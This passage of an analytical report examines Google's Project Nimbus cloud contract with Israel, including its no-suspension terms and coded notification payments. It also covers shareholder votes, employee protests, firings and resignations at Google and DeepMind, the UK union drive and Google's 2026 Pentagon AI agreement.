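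The Intercept sent Google detailed questions about what the company could see and control. Spokesperson Denise Duffy-Parkes replied with Erlingsson's December statement, which included the line that nothing had changed but did not answer the questions.

### The bar on suspension and the coded payments

In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and on accounts from people familiar with the negotiations. According to +972's article, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service, and a company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders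 or foreign courts pressed the companies to cut off Israel's access.

A Finance Ministry analysis listed only three limits on use: Israel may not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google's 2021 assessment also identified the customer's own law as the limit. The documents come from opposite sides of the deal, so their agreement on this point is good evidence.

This is hard to reconcile with the New York Times's report that Google had a right to suspend customers. Perhaps the right covers only narrow cases, or the final contract overrides it. An Israeli government memo written several months after the signing supports the second explanation. According to the memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. Google declined to tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

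A court or police force that orders a cloud company to hand over data can often forbid it to tell the customer. The contract requires the company to alert Israel to such an order through small payments to the Israeli government, which it calls "special compensation". The company must pay within 24 hours of handing over the data, and the amount is based on the telephone dialling code of the country that obtained it. A payment of 1,000 shekels stands for the United States (+1), and 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). If the company concludes that even this would break the order, it must pay 100,000 shekels, from which Israel can learn that someone has obtained its data but not who.

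Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with US law. Several experts told the Guardian that the payments could comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. Others, including former US prosecutors, thought the payments might break a legal duty of secrecy.

Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations in the US or elsewhere. Amazon denied having "any processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. All three statements deny lawbreaking, and all could be true if the clause exists but the companies have never used it. Neither company answered when reporters asked whether it had used the clause. Google's follow-up report lends the story some support, warning that Google would have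 to consult Israel, and in some cases get its approval, before answering foreign law enforcement, and that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders".

On the rest of the investigation, Google repeated that nothing had changed and called the story "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise".

### Why Microsoft could act

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, over the military's store of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft had more freedom than Google to respond, which shows the difference the contract makes. It could not necessarily see more of what its customer was doing than Google could, since it acted after journalists had reported on the calls.

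Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* explained that Microsoft had supplied the unit under a standard commercial contract and that the data sat on a server outside Israel. Nimbus data mostly stays in Israel, disputes go to arbitration, and a company that withdraws unilaterally faces heavy sanctions. Globes accused the Guardian of an anti-Israeli stance but gave much the same account of the contract. It regarded the terms as sensible protection for a state that cannot risk losing its computing services because a supplier changes its mind. According to +972, Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions.

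The comparison with Microsoft has limits. Microsoft withdrew only some products, and Globes reported a month later that the IDF still relied largely on Microsoft's servers. No one has shown Google evidence of a violation as specific as the stored phone calls, so Google's willingness to act remains untested.

### The AI Principles and the shareholders

In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, cited global competition over AI in a blog post explaining the change. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

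The change removed the public standard that critics had used to judge Google's conduct. It did not loosen the Nimbus contract, because Israel had never accepted the principles as part of it. The new version still refers to international law and human rights, but under it Google judges for itself whether "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

A few months later, investors in Google's parent company, Alphabet, voted on a proposal that Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, had filed on behalf of two shareholders. The proposal called for an independent report on how Alphabet determines whether customers' use of its technology for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms in conflict zones and other high-risk areas. Nimbus was one of the proposal's five examples, alongside work connected with Saudi Arabia, China,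 Russia and the US border.

In Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the board answered that the company already had a human rights programme, which carried out its own checks and consulted outside experts. It added that its audit committee oversaw human rights risks, and that Google's principles and terms of service governed work with customers, including governments. The board concluded that another report would not benefit shareholders. This was a reasonable general defence, but it did not mention Nimbus, and the documents had raised doubts about how much force Google's terms had there.

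Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, also recommended rejecting the proposal. Shareholders rejected it on 6 June 2025 by 11.91 billion votes to 562 million, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025), with about 4.5 percent in favour.

In October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its audit committee, according to the sponsors of another shareholder proposal. The board had cited that committee's oversight months earlier. It now says the full board and a new risk committee oversee these issues.

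Zevin returned in 2026 with Proposal 11, which asked the board to report on gaps in its control over customer and user data. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) includes Zevin's argument that the warning system and the limits on Google's power to restrict Israel appear to conflict with the Acceptable Use Policy. The board's reply described products that are "secure by default", privacy reviews and reports on government data requests. Most of the reply concerns protecting a customer's data from other people, but the investors had also asked about harm done by the customer.

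JLens, an investor group affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, objected that the proposal was meant to stigmatise Alphabet's business with a single country. Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) replied that the request applied worldwide and sought no specific assessment of Nimbus. The resolution's text supports this, although Nimbus was the only government contract named in the supporting argument. The notice also overstated its case. It said internal documents showed Google expanding its services to the military partly to "enhance surveillance", but the documents The Washington Post described did not show how the military used those services.

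Proposal 11 failed on 5 June 2026 with 6 percent support. Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, which carry 58.9 percent of the voting power, so no proposal they oppose can pass. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimated that Proposal 11 won 18.5 percent of the remaining votes, assuming every ten-vote share went against it.

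## How did Google workers use the reporting, and what did it achieve?

Google workers have cited the reporting in letters to management, campaign statements and arguments with colleagues. The reporting has not ended Project Nimbus or visibly changed its terms. Google fired dozens of people after protests in April 2024, and two years later it signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon despite employees' objections. The clearest concession to workers so far concerns their freedom to criticise Google after they leave.

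### The protests and firings of 2024

On 4 March 2024, Barak Regev, Google's managing director for Israel, was speaking at a Manhattan conference that promoted the Israeli tech industry. Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, stood up and shouted that he refused to "build technology that powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance". The audience booed him. After Hatfield was removed from the room, Regev told the crowd that a company with democratic values gives space to different opinions. Google fired Hatfield three days later.

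In *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, Perrigo (2024) published Hatfield's name for the first time on 8 April. Google said it had fired him for disrupting a colleague's presentation at an official company event, which it called "not okay, regardless of the issue". Hatfield thought Google wanted to make an example of him. He said he had already questioned Google's leaders about Nimbus, and that his manager had told him not to let his concerns affect his work. Both explanations could be true, since Google could have been enforcing an ordinary rule while also hoping to deter other employees.

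Two workers had resigned over Nimbus in the month before the article. One, Vidana Abdel Khalek, worked on trust and safety policy and announced her resignation in an email to Pichai and other leaders on 25 March. About 40 Google employees were then closely involved in organising with No Tech for Apartheid. Its members said hundreds more sympathised, but several workers told Perrigo that colleagues were afraid to speak.

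The workers gave three main reasons for their protests: the Finance Ministry had said in 2021 that the defence establishment would use Nimbus, Google's cloud included powerful AI tools, and Google seemed unable to monitor what Israel did with them. So the campaign was relying on public statements and The Intercept's 2022 documents before TIME's 12 April report on the draft contract with the Defense Ministry.

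On 16 April, four days after TIME's report, workers occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Four days is little time to plan protests on two coasts, and there is no evidence that the report prompted them. The sit-ins lasted eight hours according to TechSpot's *Ex-Google staff claim terminations over Israeli contract protest were illegal*, and ten according to No Tech for Apartheid. Police arrested nine employees.

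Google fired 28 people the next day. It called the protesters' conduct completely unacceptable and said they had made other workers feel unsafe. The campaign replied that some of the 28 had not directly taken part. Google told Fortune (2024) that all 28 were "definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings", and that it had complaints and live-streamed video to prove it.

Google then fired more workers. On 29 April workers who wanted their jobs back complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Google had unfairly fired about 50 people or put them on leave, according to an Associated Press story carried by KXLF. The Washington Post later reported that Google had fired more than 50. In *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza* (Khatami, Montes and Sim, 2024), three of the fired workers compared their treatment to retaliation against workers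 and students elsewhere. Two of them, Mohammad Khatami and Zelda Montes, had criticised Nimbus in TIME under their own names earlier in April.

US law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. A protest about an employer's customer does not obviously qualify, so the complaint argued that the sit-ins were "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", as quoted by National Review. The complaint also covered "perceived participation", which fits the claim that Google fired people who were not there. Google fired the workers for disruption, but they called the protest peaceful and non-disruptive, so the case depends partly on what happened inside the buildings. There appears to be no public ruling.

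### The reports as evidence

Nearly 200 workers at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind Gemini, signed a letter to its leaders dated 16 May 2024, a month after the sit-ins. They made up about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* made the letter public that August.

The signatories linked to TIME's April story on the Defense Ministry contract. They also linked to reports that Israel required its arms makers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon, and that its military used AI for mass surveillance and to select targets in Gaza. They named no military in the text and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". They argued that military work conflicted with the AI Principles, which still included the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

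The letter used the reporting carefully, as grounds for an inquiry. It first demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers. It also asked them to end military users' access to DeepMind technology and set up a body to prevent such access in future. TIME's own summary was less careful. It stated that Google "has a direct contract" to supply the ministry with cloud and AI services, although the document behind its April story was an unsigned draft contract for consulting.

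Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. The first assurance did not cover what customers did with DeepMind's general-purpose models. The second was much weaker than it sounded because Israel's contract had adjusted terms, which The Intercept did not report until December. By August, Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

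That same summer, more than 100 employees emailed managers and members of Google's human rights team to ask for a review of the company's work with the Israeli military. One employee told The Washington Post that Google ignored the requests. That employee, who was anonymous, is the only source for the claim, and Google declined to comment on the article. Google's human rights programme invites employees to raise concerns of this kind, so the workers were using a channel the company had offered them.

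When the Post reported in January 2025 on the requests for Vertex AI and Gemini, No Tech for Apartheid treated the story as proof of what it had been saying since 2021. The group's *On Washington Post’s reporting that Google rushed to sell the Israeli military* (2025) said the article "officially debunks Google's canned response" about Nimbus. The article seriously undermined the impression that the military was a marginal customer, but it did not disprove Google's response. Google had said that Nimbus was "not directed at" certain military workloads, and requests for access do not show what a customer ran.

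The campaign also made several errors retelling the story. It wrote that "Google executives feverishly pushed" to get AI to the Israeli military, but the Post had described employees in the cloud division. When it repeated Google's denial, it left out the word "not", presumably by accident, and reversed the meaning. It also attributed to the Israeli government the claim that Google's cloud had "directly aided combat applications". That was roughly how the Post had described what Gaby Portnoy, the Israeli cyber official, implied about Nimbus as a whole, which includes Amazon.

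Elsewhere in the statement, the campaign was more accurate about the limits of the evidence. It asked what role Google's AI had played in Gaza and how it was connected to Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system. The documents do not contain the answer to either question.

### Leaflets, links and a resignation in London

By 2025 some of the most visible protest had moved to DeepMind's London offices. An AI engineer there handed out flyers that read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?" He also emailed them about Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and urged them to join a union.

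He left Google in September 2025. According to Booth (2026), in *AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, Google concluded after meetings between the engineer and a manager that he had resigned. He denies this and has brought a claim for unfair dismissal. He says Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should have a part in war crimes, and that his leaflets and emails made him a whistleblower. Google said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not fire anyone for expressing opinions within company policy. The claim may test whether British law protects an employee who repeats public reporting to colleagues, though a tribunal could also decide it solely on whether he resigned.

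Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used the reporting more directly. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient and knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in May 2023. She learned more about it during maternity leave. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could "do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus". She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused.

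Liguori then began posting links to news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that links containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". If so, the rule covered journalists' wording as well as employees'. Only Liguori gives this account, but it suggests that articles without the word stayed up and that Google was not keeping all news of Nimbus from its staff.

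The profile of Liguori also shows how claims about Nimbus can become exaggerated when repeated. Breese wrote that Israel's Defense Ministry had used the AI tools described in The Intercept's 2022 documents to identify Palestinians, and linked to a New York Times article. That article was about soldiers using the consumer app Google Photos, not Nimbus.

Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop work in April 2026, the day after news of Google's agreement with the Pentagon, and formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military work for both the United States and Israel. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would be good for society overall.

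### The promise on criticism

Liguori spoke out despite a non-disparagement clause in her contract that barred her from criticising Google for life. She told Breese that she had been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". Two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work that October, which led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts for the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

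Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told The Washington Post that even if Google could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

In the first week of November 2026, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also said that new hires would no longer face such restrictions after their employment ended. Existing contracts did not change, so people who joined earlier rely on Google's promise not to enforce the clause.

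Breese gives Liguori part of the credit for the change. The internal protest and the Post's 3 November article probably helped too. The promise matters for future reporting because former employees can describe the company more freely than current ones. It covers criticism, but does not by itself allow anyone to publish confidential documents.

### The union drive

Two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google in spring 2026 to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. On 19 May DeepMind refused to recognise them voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* traces the union drive to widespread concern over Google's abandoned pledges on weapons and surveillance. Staff want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

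After the talks went badly, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The application covers roughly 1,000 people. John Chadfield, a CWU officer, said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to staff on both sides, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report.

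On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the staff, whose number she put at 1,200, would vote soon. She reported that much of their motivation came from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind technology in Gaza. One organiser worried more broadly about AI and authoritarian governments, including that of the United States.

A yes vote would be unusual in the technology industry, but it would not give staff a say over Nimbus. When DeepMind refused recognition in May, it described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the subjects on which British law requires an employer to bargain when a union wins recognition through the committee. Staff would have to win a right of moral refusal in negotiations, and that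 right would let individuals decline to work on a project but would not stop Google from selling the result.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a petition to Pichai against the deal, and one DeepMind researcher later said the total was around 1,000. At least 18 signatories were senior staff, some of them vice presidents, according to Quartz (2026). The petitioners wanted Google to disclose its existing Defense Department contracts and create a permanent ethics board that included employees.

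They also wanted Google to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes them calling this "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Their reasoning resembles the objection to Nimbus. If Google cannot see how a customer uses its AI, a rule against harmful uses is hard to enforce, so the surest way to prevent them is not to supply the AI.

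Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent lawful uses the government wants. Google therefore accepted terms from the Pentagon close to those it had accepted from Israel in 2021, with the customer's own law as the main limit.

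Private persuasion also failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes sending a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of the proposal, and Google eventually signed despite senior managers' insistence that it would not.

### Why did pressure work in 2018 but not now?

In 2018, many Google employees likewise learned about Project Maven partly from reports in Gizmodo and The Intercept, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. About 4,000 eventually signed the petition against it. No letter about Nimbus has drawn nearly as many signatures, and neither has the 2026 petition.

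Workers have also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies now think AI may replace some engineers. She said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2024 firings probably weakened workers further by showing that protesters could lose their jobs within a day.

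The contracts also differ. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by letting a contract expire, but Nimbus has a long term and heavy penalties for restricting the service. These terms make it much harder for Google to concede, though there is no sign that its leaders have wanted to. The terms also don't explain the Pentagon agreement, which Google was still free to reject when employees began to object.

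Competition explains more of that decision. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia agreed to similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's managers could reasonably conclude that refusing would hurt the company far more than it had in 2018.

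The evidence about Nimbus may also be less persuasive to undecided colleagues. The Maven reports described a known task, while most of the Nimbus documents show only access to general tools. Microsoft's case suggests that specific evidence matters. The company fired Hossam Nasr, an employee who organised a vigil for Palestinians on its campus in October 2024, but it cut off an Israeli unit the next year after journalists reported exactly what the unit was storing. Microsoft's contract also allowed it to act.

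### The case for supplying the military

After the Pentagon agreement, Google's leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Wolman (2026), in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, reported Google's position that all its contracts comply with its AI Principles, including human oversight and respect for international law. Google's stance rests on the argument Hassabis and Manyika made in 2025 for helping democracies with national security.

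Supporters of Nimbus can apply the same reasoning to Israel, which has an elected government and where Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. On this view, Israel's voters and courts should decide how its army uses lawfully bought computers, and a foreign company's employees should not be able to switch them off during a war. If Google refused, little might change for Palestinians, because the military could use Amazon instead.

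Critics reply that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's elections, so accountability to Israeli voters does little to protect them. The point about Amazon also doesn't address the critics' objection, which is largely about their own part in the war. Khalek told Perrigo that a company is "far from being neutral" if it supplies AI to a government it knows is misusing it.

Some workers would accept less than an end to military sales. Jackie Kay, a DeepMind research engineer, told Perrigo that to feel comfortable contributing to a model sold through Google's cloud, she would want Google to be able to revoke access if a customer used it for surveillance or military purposes that broke international norms. According to the leaked contract documents, Google gave up that power when it signed Nimbus.
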